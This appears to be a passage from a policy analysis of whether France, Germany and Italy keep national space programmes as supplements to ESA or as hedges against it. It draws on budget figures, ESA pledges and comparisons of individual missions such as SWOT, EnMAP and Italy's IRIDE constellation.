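Many states face a similar choice about nuclear weapons because they rely on the protection of an ally that might one day withdraw it. Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), describes *nuclear hedging* as keeping the option to acquire nuclear weapons within weeks to a few years, using a state's own technical base. Vipin Narang, in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), uses the term "insurance hedging" for states that prepare such an option in case an ally abandons them.

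This suggests that a hedge can be much cheaper than the programme it would replace. A state might keep engineers, test facilities and a few small satellites, and expand only if the shared programme begins to fail. The saving depends on having enough warning to expand in time. Keeping skills might be an adequate hedge against the slow decline of an ESA programme, but it would not be enough to build a reconnaissance satellite during a crisis.

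Nuclear history also supports the idea that states hedge more when they trust their partners less. South Korea began secret weapons work in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew an army division from the country, and American pressure later helped to stop it. Nuclear history is a weaker guide to how partners respond to space programmes, because a nuclear hedge frightens neighbours and allies alike, whereas Germany has little reason to fear an Italian Earth-observation satellite and may even want its data. Space hedges should therefore survive more easily within a pooled programme.

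### Why one programme can be both

A nuclear power industry produces electricity whether or not the state ever wants a bomb. Many space programmes are similar: they have an everyday use and would become more valuable if the pool failed. The government should then add the two benefits together and keep the programme if

v + p × L > c

If the earlier system, which costs €1.5 billion, would prevent the full €20 billion loss, its value as insurance at a 5% risk is €1 billion. It also produces images worth €1 billion to farmers and mapmakers while the pool is working. Neither benefit alone covers the cost, but together they come to €2 billion, so at that risk the programme is justified only as both a supplement and a hedge. Counting the images lowers the break-even risk from 7.5% to 2.5%, so the programme can be worthwhile even for a state that largely trusts the pool.

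The French catalogue of objects in orbit, which CNES is developing for the armed forces, is a real example. It will help them to avoid collisions however reliable France's partners are. It should also reduce France's dependence on foreign data, and the military Space Command will add classified information that France cannot share. France also belongs to an EU partnership for tracking objects in space. The French Government supports the partnership partly because it helps to pay for France's own military capabilities, so the shared programme is helping to fund a national hedge.

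### What each view predicts

Since official reasons are mixed and sometimes self-serving, what governments do is better evidence. The two tests lead to different expectations.

| What to examine | If it is a supplement | If it is a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | Gaps in the pool's work, or preparation for its contracts | Vital functions, including those the pool already provides |
| Loss of trust in the pool | Little change | Growth |
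| Long record of success by the pool | Little change, or more preparation for contracts | Cuts |
| Dependence on the pool | Acceptable | As little as possible |

The first row follows from what makes *v* and *L* large. A second satellite that measures the same thing as ESA's adds little while ESA's is working, so a supplement should do something else. A hedge is most valuable where losing the pool's service would harm the state most, so it should duplicate the pool's core work.

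The hedge test also predicts the order in which governments will protect different functions. At a 5% risk, a national system is worth having only if it prevents a loss of more than 20 times its cost. At 10%, the threshold falls to ten times. As trust falls, governments should therefore start with the functions that have the highest ratio of loss to cost and add the others later.

The OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026) reports that France's contributions to ESA go mainly to Earth observation and launchers, while its national civil programme concentrates on strategic autonomy and research and development. The national programme therefore seems to fill gaps in ESA's work more than duplicate it, although "strategic autonomy" is broad enough to include programmes kept as a hedge.

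Postponements also offer evidence about why states kept national programmes. Insurance is useless if it has lapsed when the state needs it, so a government short of money should delay supplements before hedges. *Amendement N°II-CF1577* (Henriet and Bouloux, 2025), a French budget amendment, reports that cuts had forced CNES to take €80 million from its reserves and postpone some programmes, while French money already held at ESA absorbed the reduction there. Ministers evidently did not regard everything CNES does as urgent insurance. However, the amendment does not name the postponed programmes, so the vital ones may have been spared.

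A war makes reconnaissance satellites more useful however well a country's partners behave, so *v* can rise at the same time as *p*. Growth in national programmes after 2022 would therefore fit either explanation. Changes in the pool's funding are more informative. A government that simply needs more from space has reason to spend more on both national and shared systems, whereas one that has lost faith in the pool should move money out of it.

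## What the budgets of France, Germany and Italy show

France, Germany and Italy each pledged more to ESA in November 2025 than three years earlier, so none was withdrawing from the pool. They may still have funded the increase by cutting their own programmes. If pooling crowds out national spending, each extra euro for ESA should take some money from the national programme, and after fifty years that programme should have little left.

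A simple measure of crowding out is

k = fall in national spending ÷ rise in ESA spending

If a government pays ESA €100 million more and cuts its national programme by €40 million, k is 0.4. At k = 1, ESA money replaces national money euro for euro. At k = 0, national spending is unchanged, and if k is negative, it rises along with the ESA contribution. Strictly, the cut should be measured against what the government would otherwise have spent on its national programme, which nobody can observe. Budgets show only the change from one year to the next, and in all three countries even that depends heavily on what the authorities count.

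### The pledges of November 2025

ESA's members pledged €22.1 billion in Bremen, up from €16.9 billion at the previous such meeting, in Paris in 2022. Germany pledged about €5.4 billion at current prices, or €5.1 billion on the price basis that ESA uses, according to DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025). France pledged €3.67 billion according to Altagrove's *France's Macron urges faster military space development*, a trade-press report, or €3.6 billion according to Chaize (2025), in *Recherche et enseignement supérieur*, a French Senate opinion on the 2026 budget. Italy pledged €3.5 billion, according to ASI's *Report Annuale 2025* (2026).

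| | 2022 pledge | 2025 pledge | Change | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €3.5bn | €5.1bn | +46% | 21% | 23% |
| France | €3.2bn | €3.6bn | +12% | 19% | 16% |
| Italy | €3.1bn | €3.5bn | +13.5% | 18% | 16% |
| All members | €16.9bn | €22.1bn | +31% | | |

Euro-area consumer prices rose by about 7% between the two meetings, so the French and Italian increases were fairly small in real terms. Both countries' shares fell because Germany raised its pledge much more and the other members together raised theirs by nearly 40%.

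Sources differ on how much Italy pledged in 2022. ASI puts the 2025 increase at 13.5% but also gives the earlier pledge as €2.8 billion, which would make the increase 25%. The European Science Foundation (2026) also uses €2.8 billion and says it covers 2023–2025. Corte dei conti's *Determinazione e relazione sul risultato del controllo eseguito sulla gestione finanziaria* (2024), the Italian court of auditors' report on ASI, gives a total of over €3 billion and an Italian share of 18.2%. That share of €16.9 billion is €3.1 billion, and a rise from €3.1 billion to €3.5 billion matches ASI's 13.5%. The larger figure is therefore probably the one to compare with 2025, and the smaller one may leave out money due in later years.

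Each of these pledges covers more than one year. According to the Corte dei conti, ministers approve spending for three to five years, depending on the programme. The German pledge includes about €824 million for five years of the science programme and €292 million from the defence ministry, which had not contributed before.

Adding up the tables that ESA published after the meeting would not give a more reliable total, because they use different price years for different programmes and some lines appear to include money that members had pledged earlier. For the EU's Copernicus satellites, ESA's table lists €926 million for Germany in 2019 prices, while DLR counts only €282 million for Copernicus among the German pledges in Bremen.

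### France: three totals

Altagrove, reporting on a CNES briefing in January 2026, puts the French space budget for 2025 at €2.37 billion, of which €1.091 billion went to ESA programmes. That leaves about €1.28 billion, or 54%, outside ESA. The OECD puts French civil space spending in the same year at €2.443 billion. CNES puts its own 2024 budget at €3.029 billion.

The OECD, which uses one definition throughout, found that French spending rose slightly in real terms from 2024 to 2025. The Altagrove figure for 2025 is more than a fifth lower than the CNES figure for 2024, but that gap almost certainly comes mainly from differences in what each total includes.

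CNES's total is almost €600 million higher than the OECD's, although the OECD's should be the largest of the three because it includes France's contribution to Eumetsat and an estimate of what France pays towards the EU Space Programme, neither of which goes to CNES. The most likely reason is that CNES also works for the armed forces and earns income from contracts, whereas the OECD counts only civil government money. CNES may also include funds carried over from earlier years. It gives no breakdown with the figure, so the size of each part is a guess.

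The OECD total allows a closer estimate of France's civil national programme. The EU Space Programme has about €14.9 billion for 2021–2027, or €2.1 billion a year. France accounts for roughly a sixth of the EU's national income, so its estimated share is about €350 million a year. Subtracting that and the €1,091 million for ESA from the OECD total leaves about €1.0 billion for the national programme and Eumetsat together. On either of the 2025 figures, France therefore spends about as much outside ESA as through it. If ESA received a similar sum in 2024, 64% of the CNES total for that year was spent outside ESA, but some of that money probably paid for military work.

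### Germany: an agency and a research centre

Germany looks much more committed to pooling at first. According to DLR's *Financing*, the German Space Agency at DLR had €1,578 million in 2024, with 79% (about €1,247 million) for ESA and 21% (about €331 million) for the national space programme.

But DLR is also a research centre, and it received another €545.6 million that year for its own space research, in subjects such as Earth observation, launch technology and robotics. Germany directs this work outside ESA, so it belongs with the national programme. Including it raises national spending to €877 million out of €2,124 million, or 41%. The higher share is fairer to compare with France's, since the CNES budget already pays for its engineers and technical centres.

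The 41% includes some money counted twice. DLR received €66 million from ESA in 2024 across all its research fields, and the ESA column already includes that money. If all of it went to space research, removing it lowers the national share to 39%. DLR may also have won research money from the national space programme, and the agency's €331 million already includes any such money. Outside sources supplied 47% of DLR's total financing. Removing 47% of the space research money would lower the national share to 33%, but that is probably too large a correction, because some outside funding came from bodies whose money appears nowhere else in the sum. The national share seems to be roughly between a third and two-fifths.

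Germany and France spend almost the same in total on civil space. The OECD puts the German budget at €2,457 million in 2025, using the same definition as for France. Germany spends a much smaller share of its GDP, 0.055% compared with 0.082% in France.

### Italy: commitments, income and plans

In 2022, the three Italian Space Agency directorates responsible for space programmes and international affairs committed €906 million. Of this, €679 million (75%) went to ESA, according to Italy's court of auditors. Most of the remaining €227 million went to national, bilateral and other international programmes.

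The proportions look very different in ASI's three-year plan. For 2025, ASI allocates €935 million of about €2,455 million in planned spending to ESA, leaving 62% for everything else. However, planned spending exceeds that year's income by €800 million, so much of it must be money left over from earlier years. ASI says newly funded projects often need about two years before work begins. Of the €1,655 million ASI expected to receive in 2025, 43% was for purposes other than ESA, including its own running costs. Some of the recent growth outside ESA came from Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan, which is temporary.

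The plan's figures for later years are even less reliable, because ASI drew it up before the Bremen meeting, when the government had not yet provided money for the new pledge or for many national projects. Expected income outside ESA falls to €372 million in 2026 and €122 million in 2027. Funding for ESA falls to €789 million and then €350 million, although Italy did not intend to cut its ESA funding by more than half.

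| Measure, in millions of euros | Total | Through ESA | Outside ESA | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France 2025, budget reported from the CNES briefing | 2,370 | 1,091 | 1,279 | 54% |
| France 2025, OECD total less estimated EU share | 2,090 | 1,091 | 1,000 | 48% |
| Germany 2024, German Space Agency | 1,578 | 1,247 | 331 | 21% |
| Germany 2024, with DLR's space research | 2,124 | 1,247 | 877 | 41% |
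| Italy 2022, ASI programme commitments | 906 | 679 | 227 | 25% |
| Italy 2025, ASI income | 1,655 | 935 | 720 | 43% |
| Italy 2025, ASI planned spending | 2,455 | 935 | 1,520 | 62% |

The national share of the space budget is 21% or 41% for Germany and 25% or 62% for Italy, depending on which figures are used. Selective use of these figures could therefore support either the view that ESA has largely absorbed national programmes or the opposite. Even the lowest figures count against the strong form of the absorption view, since a fifth of the budget is a lot to remain national after half a century of integrating "as completely as possible". These are also mostly civil figures, and including military programmes would raise the national shares further.

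### Do ESA and national spending trade off?

The German pledge puts a rough upper limit on crowding out. Germany promised ESA about €1.6 billion more in 2025 than in 2022, which is between €320 million and €530 million a year if spread over three to five years. The national programme managed by the German Space Agency cost about €331 million in 2024. For k to equal 1, Germany would have to abolish almost all of that programme or cut deeply into DLR's research as well. Germany evidently does not plan to abolish the programme, because DLR still expects it to supply a central instrument for LISA, an ESA mission to detect gravitational waves. The defence ministry's €292 million also covers nearly a fifth of the increase. Most of the rest is therefore probably new money, though governments sometimes pay less than they pledge, or pay later.

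Earlier German figures are less helpful because DLR gives the split between ESA and the national programme only for 2024. The German Space Agency's total budget grew by 19% from 2022 to 2024, or roughly 10% after inflation. The longest series, from the OECD, shows that German civil space funding has been stable since 2015. This could mean that rising payments to ESA crowded out national spending, or that neither changed much.

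Italy has the longest record of payments to ESA. The Corte dei conti gives these contributions:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian contribution to ESA, in millions of euros | 478 | 502 | 684 | 640 | 679 |

The 2021 figure includes €48 million to settle contributions outstanding from 2015–2016, so the payment for 2021 itself was lower. By 2025 the funding available for ESA had reached €935 million. ASI's resources for other purposes also seem to have grown between 2022 and 2025, from €227 million to €720 million, even on the cautious measure of income. These two figures are not directly comparable, because only the 2025 figure includes ASI's running costs. But the increase is too large for running costs to explain, so k was probably negative in this period.

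The way Italy paid for the increase helps to explain this. In 2017 ASI's ordinary state grant covered the entire ESA contribution, but by 2024 it covered only about 45%. The government made up the difference with separate funds, including €1,526 million for 2023–2026 to meet the pledges made in Paris. Italy could therefore pay more to ESA without cutting the ordinary grant's funding for national work by the same amount.

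National programmes and ESA still competed to some extent for the grant. After two cuts reduced it from €499 million to €450 million, ASI proposed taking the second cut from the part reserved for ESA and giving slightly more to its own running costs. The prime minister's office agreed. The separate funds still covered what Italy owed ESA until the end of 2026, although the accounts make it look as if national spending crowded out ESA. ASI also asked the government to pay for all optional ESA programmes from a dedicated budget line, so that it would have more room for urgent work of its own. This request suggests that ASI thinks ESA programmes and its own work compete for money.

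The trade-off between national programmes and ESA contributions is clearest when money is short. According to Chaize, the French government cancelled €94.5 million of its space research budget in April 2025 and proposed cancelling another €99 million in its end-of-year budget bill. It then agreed to a larger ESA pledge in late November. CNES's chief executive, François Jacq, said a €100 million reduction, probably the second of these cuts, would delay some programmes and might end others. Henriet and Bouloux reported that an earlier round of cuts had also affected CNES's own work more than ESA's.

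The ESA pledge helps to explain where the French cuts fell, though it did not cause them, since the government was also cancelling money for other research. A government that has signed up to an ESA programme owes its share to the other participants, and the Corte dei conti describes Italy's ESA commitments as obligations that Italy cannot reduce. A national project that is still waiting for a contract is much easier to delay. ASI's plan shows a similar pattern. Italy's payments to ESA were funded until the end of 2026, while ASI wanted another €1.6 billion for current and new national projects in 2025–2027. Agencies usually want more than they get, so the size of that gap is weak evidence. Still, ESA and national spending seem able to grow together when budgets rise, while the national programme seems to take more of the cuts when they fall.

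Fair return also puts pressure on France to pledge more to ESA. Chaize reports that the French government had considered a historically low pledge before Bremen, until industry and the Senate, among others, pushed for more. He had told his committee that pledging less than €4.5 billion could do lasting harm to French companies. France would still have received its fair return on a smaller pledge, but its share of the total would have shrunk, and Chaize feared that satellite manufacturers, which had already cut jobs, would lose much of their own share. A large German pledge can therefore push France to pay ESA more for reasons unrelated to the merits of its national programme.

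### What budget shares leave out

Countries often spend money outside ESA to support ESA missions. ESA's science programme pays for the satellite, the launch and operations, while members develop the instruments. The German instrument for LISA therefore counts as national spending, although it would be useless if ESA cancelled the mission. Italy is responsible for six sensors on the same mission, and it built the 26 telescopes of PLATO, ESA's planned observatory for planets around other stars. Each new ESA science mission thus gives national agencies a reason to spend more, which pushes k below zero without any government wanting greater independence. Spending can also be misread in the other direction, because a state may pay ESA to manage an otherwise national project.

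The national share of a country's space spending also doesn't show whether a national programme is a hedge or a supplement, or whether it duplicates someone else's work. If Germany spends €50 million on a radar, its budget looks the same whether or not Italy is developing the same one. The share can also fall while the national programme grows. If ESA payments rise from €1,000 million to €1,400 million and national spending rises from €300 million to €350 million, the national share drops from 23% to 20%.

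The largest unknown is what each state would have spent without ESA. Suppose France now spends €1.1 billion through ESA and €1.0 billion nationally. If it would have spent €1.0 billion without ESA, ESA has displaced no national spending. If it would have spent €2.1 billion, ESA has displaced a euro of national spending for every euro it received. If it would have spent €1.5 billion, ESA has displaced €0.5 billion while receiving €1.1 billion, so k is about 0.45. Today's budget would be the same in all three cases. The third seems more plausible than either extreme, since France had its own rockets and satellites before ESA existed but could hardly have paid for every ESA mission alone.

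A better test would follow many members over several decades and check whether national space spending regularly fell after increases in ESA payments that governments did not choose. If it did, pooling would be the likely cause. Some increases in mandatory contributions are of this kind, because a member's share depends on its income relative to the others' and can rise when another member's economy shrinks. But mandatory contributions are the smaller part of ESA's money. The test would not work for optional pledges, because governments choose them at around the same time as their national budgets, often on the advice of the same agency, so a change in enthusiasm for space can change both.

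## National missions and bilateral deals in science and Earth observation

Checking whether a national satellite repeats the work of a shared one means comparing individual missions with their nearest equivalents at ESA or in Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme. Budgets cannot show this overlap. The missions below are mainly civil, although Italy's COSMO-SkyMed also serves the armed forces.

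| Mission | First launch | Partner | Purpose | Nearest ESA or Copernicus mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWOT (France) | 2022 | NASA | Map the height of oceans, lakes and rivers | Sentinel-6 |
| SVOM (France) | 2024 | China | Detect gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from distant stellar explosions | INTEGRAL, which stopped observing in 2025 |
| MicroCarb (France) | 2025 | United Kingdom | Measure carbon dioxide in the air | CO2M, in development |
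| TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X (Germany) | 2007 | Airbus | Take sharp radar images and map the height of land | Sentinel-1 |
| GRACE-FO (Germany) | 2018 | NASA | Track water and ice through changes in gravity | GOCE (2009–2013) and NGGM, in development |
| EnMAP (Germany) | 2022 | None | Identify crops, soils and minerals by their colour spectrum | CHIME, in development |
| COSMO-SkyMed (Italy) | 2007 | Italian defence ministry | Take sharp radar images for civil and military users | Sentinel-1 |
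| PRISMA (Italy) | 2019 | None | Same as EnMAP | CHIME, in development |
| LuGRE (Italy) | 2025 | NASA | Test satellite navigation on the Moon | Moonlight, in development |

### Gaps in ESA's programmes

Most of these missions measured something that no ESA satellite was measuring when they launched. SWOT, for example, maps water heights across a band about 120 km wide by comparing the echoes that reach two antennas ten metres apart. An ordinary radar altimeter, such as the one on Sentinel-6, measures sea height only along the line directly beneath the satellite. SWOT can therefore map many rivers and lakes that older satellites missed. The mission cost about $1.2 billion. NASA supplied most of the new radar and the launch, while CNES supplied the body of the satellite and a conventional altimeter.

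France worked with NASA on SWOT because the two had measured the oceans together since 1992, when they launched the TOPEX/Poseidon satellite. Part of that work has since moved into the shared European programme. Eumetsat and the American weather agency joined the later satellites in the series, and since 2020 Sentinel-6 has continued the same measurements as part of Copernicus. ESA also plans a wide-swath radar like SWOT's for the next generation of Sentinel-3. A bilateral mission can therefore test a method that the shared programme later adopts.

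GRACE-FO uses two satellites about 220 km apart. When the leading one approaches a region with more mass, such as a full aquifer, it speeds up slightly and the gap between them widens. Monthly gravity maps based on these changes show where groundwater and ice are disappearing. ESA's GOCE mapped gravity in finer detail but could not track changes from month to month. According to the Italian Space Agency, GOCE's planned successor, NGGM, should be able to track them.

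Germany paid about €77 million for GRACE-FO and NASA paid about $430 million. Some of NASA's money went to the Airbus factory in Friedrichshafen, which built both satellites. Germany therefore got a leading scientific role and much of the industrial work for roughly a sixth of the cost, a far better deal than fair return would normally allow.

Gaps also arise because ESA's members cannot fund every good proposal. In November 2015 ESA chose FLEX, a mission to monitor plant health, over CarbonSat, which would have measured carbon dioxide. The following month France announced funding for MicroCarb, a carbon dioxide mission that the United Kingdom later joined. MicroCarb measures along a narrow track, whereas the Copernicus CO2M satellites will cover a much wider area. Much of MicroCarb's value therefore comes from the data it can provide before CO2M is working, and from what its engineers learn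 for later missions.

In science, a government cannot fill such a gap simply by paying ESA more, because ESA's formula fixes its contribution to the science programme. Stephant, Kolehmainen and colleagues (2025) write in *Analysis of the scientific program and the human and robotic exploration programs*, a study commissioned by ASI, that this fixed contribution can limit Italy's role. They suggest that Italy can do more by supplying instruments for ESA missions and joining optional programmes. Italy can also expand its role through missions with other agencies.

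Competition for places is also stiff. ASI reports that in early 2025 ESA invited proposals for one small science mission, which would cost ESA €205 million and launch in about 2034. Scientists from all the member states can compete for it. France avoided such a contest by working with China on SVOM, a gamma-ray burst mission. France provided two of the four telescopes and detectors, and China provided the other two as well as the satellite and the rocket. ESA considered its own gamma-ray burst mission, THESEUS, but in 2021 chose a Venus orbiter instead.

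### Overlap between members

National missions have duplicated each other more than they have duplicated ESA's. Italy launched its first COSMO-SkyMed satellite on 8 June 2007, and Germany launched TerraSAR-X a week later. Both carry X-band radars that can pick out details about a metre across. Italy launched PRISMA in 2019, and Germany followed with EnMAP in 2022. Both split sunlight reflected from the ground into more than 200 narrow colour bands and produce images 30 km across with pixels 30 metres wide.

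An advocate of absorption could reasonably argue that Italy and Germany have twice each paid to design much the same satellite. PRISMA cost about €126 million, and half of that would have paid for a useful instrument on another mission.

However, a second satellite is useful even if it is identical to the first. The equator is about 40,000 km long. A satellite that crosses it in daylight 15 times a day, recording a strip 30 km wide, covers 450 km of it a day and needs about 89 days to cover it all, while two such satellites need about 44. The waste therefore comes more from designing a second type of satellite than from building a second satellite. CHIME, the Copernicus mission that will do similar work, should record a strip about 130 km wide and cover the equator in roughly 21 days. Two small national missions were a poor substitute for one large shared mission, but CHIME will not fly until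 around the end of the decade.

EnMAP also supports the German claim that national projects prepare companies for shared ones. OHB, the German company that built it, later won the contract for CHIME's main instrument, and Italian companies are contributing to CHIME too. It is hard to say how much EnMAP helped, because OHB was already a large supplier and fair return steers some work to Germany anyway.

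Italy and Germany each wanted something from their radar satellites that a joint mission would have complicated. The Italian defence ministry co-owns COSMO-SkyMed. Germany developed TerraSAR-X with a company, now part of Airbus, that paid part of the cost and received the commercial rights to the images. In 2007 Germany also passed a law to control the sale of detailed satellite data. In 2010 it added a nearly identical satellite, TanDEM-X, which flew so close to the first that together they could measure the height of the ground. The pair mapped all of the Earth's land surface. Copernicus now supplies its users with an elevation model based on their data, so the pooled programme did not have to build its own mission to collect it.

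### What a bilateral deal offers

A government that works through its own agency can choose a partner without persuading 22 other governments. The Italian Space Agency (ASI) reports that in 2025 alone it signed agreements with Israel, South Korea, Turkey, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. That June, an Italian-Chinese mission, CSES-2, launched from Jiuquan to study the Earth's geophysical properties. This freedom matters most with China, because American law has largely barred NASA from working with it directly since 2011. ESA can also work with China, and has developed the SMILE mission jointly with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. National deals are therefore easier to agree, but they do not usually give a country access to partners that are unavailable through ESA.

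A bilateral deal also gives a country direct standing with the partner. ESA negotiates with NASA on behalf of all its members, and Italy is one voice among them. Italy dealt directly with NASA on LuGRE, an experiment whose Italian receiver landed on the Moon in March 2025 aboard an American commercial lander and showed that navigation signals meant for users on Earth can be used at that distance. Italy is also developing a habitation module for the lunar surface, as part of NASA's Artemis programme. ASI says that NASA regards Italy as its priority partner for science missions. Other agencies might dispute that, but it shows what Italy thinks it gains from bilateral deals.

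A country's bilateral partnerships and its ESA membership can support each other. ESA is developing Moonlight, a communications and navigation service for the Moon, and ASI has studied a radio beacon on the lunar surface that would improve it. Experience from LuGRE should help Italian firms win this kind of work. Stephant and colleagues find that Italy has built its strong position in exploration both by working directly with the United States and through ESA. The name of Germany's national programme reflects the same idea. DLR translates it as the National Space Programme for Innovation and international Cooperation.

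Control of data is probably the most important benefit in Earth observation. Copernicus data is free to everyone, so Italy does not need its own satellites to see the images. But the Sentinel satellites mostly follow a fixed observation plan, and an Italian official cannot normally have one photograph a damaged bridge tonight. A satellite's owner can decide what it observes and may also control who sees the images. Italy helped to build the radar for Argentina's SAOCOM satellites, and in return, ASI says, it has exclusive rights to their data over Europe and the Mediterranean. Data can also be useful in diplomacy. Italy runs a space centre at Malindi in Kenya and gives Kenya access to PRISMA and COSMO-SkyMed images of Kenyan territory.

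ASI is developing a national mission to replace data from the SAOCOM satellites, which have reached the end of their planned lives. SAOCOM used the L-band, a lower radar frequency that penetrates vegetation better than the X-band. The new mission appears to duplicate ROSE-L, a satellite Copernicus plans in the same band, but ASI describes the two as having strong synergies. ASI also says the mission will give Italy access to all three main radar bands, with Italian satellites covering the L-band and X-band and Copernicus's Sentinel-1 covering the C-band. This plan fits the supplement view better than the hedge view, because a country that expected Copernicus to fail would be unlikely to rely on it for the C-band.

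The argument that national and bilateral missions are faster is much weaker. France and China began studying SVOM in the mid-2000s and launched it in 2024. EnMAP also took more than 15 years from the first plans to launch, and MERLIN, the Franco-German methane satellite, has been in preparation since about 2010. A bilateral mission needs fewer parties to agree, but if one partner is late or short of money, there is no third partner to make up the difference.

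Either partner can also pull out. In October 2025 ASI listed seven NASA missions with Italian involvement that were at risk of cancellation, including Swift and Fermi, which observe gamma rays, and VERITAS, a Venus orbiter. Italy had invested heavily, and instruments for the missions still in development were at an advanced stage. ASI kept all seven in its plan and said it would consider finishing them with other partners if NASA withdrew. ESA suffered similar losses on ExoMars when NASA left in 2012 and when Russia's role ended in 2022. ESA's members shared the cost of those failures, but Italy would bear the loss on its own instruments alone. A bilateral mission with NASA would therefore offer little protection to a country that distrusts Washington.

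### Italy's IRIDE constellation

IRIDE, the satellite constellation that Italy hired ESA to manage, is the country's largest recent Earth-observation programme. Of its €1.07 billion budget, €797 million comes from Italy's recovery plan and €273 million from a complementary national fund, according to ESA's *IRIDE’s PNRR Funding*. The recovery plan is Italy's share of the money that the EU borrowed after the Covid-19 pandemic, and nearly two-thirds of the plan as a whole is loans that Italy has to repay.

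The minister for technological innovation signed an agreement with ESA on 22 December 2021. The government and the future users set the objectives, ESA manages the technical and industrial work, ASI contributes technical oversight, and Italian companies build the system. More than 47 companies won contracts, according to SpaceNews.

One likely reason for hiring ESA was the deadline attached to the recovery money. ESA's *IRIDE* (2023) records that ESA had to award every contract by 31 March 2023 and did so. ASI, a small agency, was managing more than 15 other contracts funded by the same plan. Even after recruiting in 2025, it had 466 permanent staff, and it hoped to have nearly 600 by the end of 2026. ESA already had people who knew how to buy satellites, and its Earth-observation centre is at Frascati, near Rome.

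IRIDE's first satellite reached orbit in January 2025, about three years after the agreement, while most ESA missions take far longer. The comparison favours IRIDE because its satellites are small (the Eaglet II weighs about 25 kg). Still, ESA manages both kinds of project, which suggests that some of the delay in its own programmes comes from the need for many governments to agree, rather than from its engineers.

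By October 2026 IRIDE had 39 of its planned 68 satellites in orbit, according to ESA's *Italy’s IRIDE completes Eaglet II constellation* (2026). All 39 take optical images. *I primi sei satelliti radar di IRIDE, costruiti da Thales Alenia Space* (Maglione, 2026) reports that the first six radar satellites were at the launch site in French Guiana at the end of November. ESA said in 2023 that the whole programme would be complete by mid-2026, but ASI's *Satellite Constellation for Earth Observation* now gives the end of 2028. ASI also says that IRIDE met its recovery-plan target for satellites in orbit seven months early, which is consistent with the delay because that target covered only the first constellations.

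The arrangements for using IRIDE are national. Operations began in July 2026, and ESA started handing the system over to its owner, ASI. Italian public bodies have free, exclusive access in the first phase, and companies and foreign users will get access later (Romano 2026, *Iride, il programma italiano di osservazione della Terra entra nella fase operativa*). In an ordinary optional programme, ESA would have kept ownership, and other participating countries would have had a say in what the satellites did.

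ASI says that IRIDE should complement Copernicus, stimulate Italian industry and give the country a powerful tool of space diplomacy. It will offer more frequent images of Italy and services designed for Italian users, but it overlaps with both Italy's existing satellites and Europe's. Two of its six constellations carry X-band radars, as COSMO-SkyMed does, and another will do the same kind of colour analysis as PRISMA. COSMO-SkyMed and PRISMA have only a few satellites between them, so extra coverage is useful. It is much less clear that Italy would have spent over €1 billion on it without the recovery money.

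That money also left Italy with costs to meet later. ASI says the most critical problem after the handover is the cost of keeping IRIDE running, and it wants partners to help use and maintain the system. It has asked for more funds to buy launches, adapt IRIDE for commercial use and operate it from the second quarter of 2026. Small satellites in low orbit typically last only a few years, so Italy will soon have to decide whether to replace IRIDE's satellites from its ordinary budget.

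### ESA as a contractor

Article IX(2) of the Convention lets ESA help with its members' outside projects if they fall within ESA's general purpose and the members concerned pay the resulting costs. Approval requires a two-thirds majority, which is at least 16 votes if all 23 members take part. Eight members could therefore block a project, though they would have little reason to refuse ESA work that someone else was paying for.

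Under the article, a national project is very different from an optional programme. Other members do not contribute to the budget, so they do not vote on the design or the choice of contractors. Fair return does not apply, because the country is spending its own money and can give the work to its own industry. Annex IV still applies, but its duty to offer work to other members is easy to satisfy. The Italian Space Agency describes IRIDE as "entirely developed in Italy".

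ESA gets 7.9% of its 2026 budget from contracts to manage satellite projects for individual governments, according to Altagrove's *ESA 2026 budget up 7.6% with early effect of ministerial conference* (2026). That is about €650 million of €8.26 billion, roughly twice what the German Space Agency's national programme cost in 2024. Many of the contracts use EU recovery money, so the figure may fall once that money runs out. Spain, Portugal and Poland also have national programmes under way.

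In January 2026, Aschbacher expected ESA to oversee the launch of 48 Earth-observation satellites that year. The schedule included 33 for IRIDE and 11 for Greece, apparently leaving only about four for anyone else. Anyone who judged the pool by the number of satellites it launched that year would therefore mostly be counting national programmes, even though the national satellites are small and a single Sentinel can cost more than dozens of them.

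Greece's National Small Satellite Programme has a budget of about €200 million, also from recovery money. Its satellites will watch for wildfires, monitor land and sea, and test communications technology. Unlike Italy, Greece has little space industry, and much of the work has gone to foreign companies with Greek subsidiaries, such as OroraTech of Germany, which makes wildfire sensors. The Greek space centre is also small and new. ESA supplies expertise that Greece would otherwise have had to build up over many years, and this probably made a national programme possible.

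Whether this counts as absorption depends on what the pool is supposed to absorb. Heseltine and the other ministers who wanted integration in the 1970s hoped that governments would stop pursuing separate aims. IRIDE and the Greek programme still serve separate aims. In each case, the national government chose the purpose, pays for the programme and keeps the satellites. If an earthquake in Italy and a flood in Poland happen on the same day, IRIDE's satellites will image Italy first, because ASI directs them.

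Advocates of absorption can still point out that ESA engineers now know the design of several national systems and can identify where they overlap or could share equipment. Greece may never build a large space agency, because it can hire ESA. If other small countries do the same, Europe could end up with many national programmes but few national organisations capable of running them. Governments would then depend on ESA to build their satellites, so the satellites would offer little protection if ESA collapsed. They would still protect governments from being served last, because that risk arises after launch, when the government that owns the satellites controls them. On balance, IRIDE and the Greek programme are still national programmes, with ESA as their contractor.

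### Verdicts on the missions

The verdicts below apply the supplement and hedge tests to each mission.

| Mission | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SWOT | Supplement | It makes a new measurement, and depends too much on NASA to be good insurance |
| SVOM | Supplement | It gives France a leading role in a field for which ESA had no new mission |
| MicroCarb | Supplement | It fills a gap until CO2M is working |
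| TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X | Supplement | They produced images and an elevation map that Copernicus lacked |
| GRACE-FO | Supplement | ESA had no mission that tracked monthly changes in gravity |
| EnMAP | Supplement | It came years before CHIME and prepared industry for it |
| COSMO-SkyMed | Unclear | It serves vital military needs, but ESA has offered no equivalent |
| PRISMA | Supplement | It also came years before CHIME |
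| LuGRE | Supplement | It gives Italy experience and standing with NASA |
| IRIDE | Unclear | Italian users come first, but temporary funding may explain much of it |
| Greek small satellites | Probably supplement | They serve local needs, especially wildfire detection |

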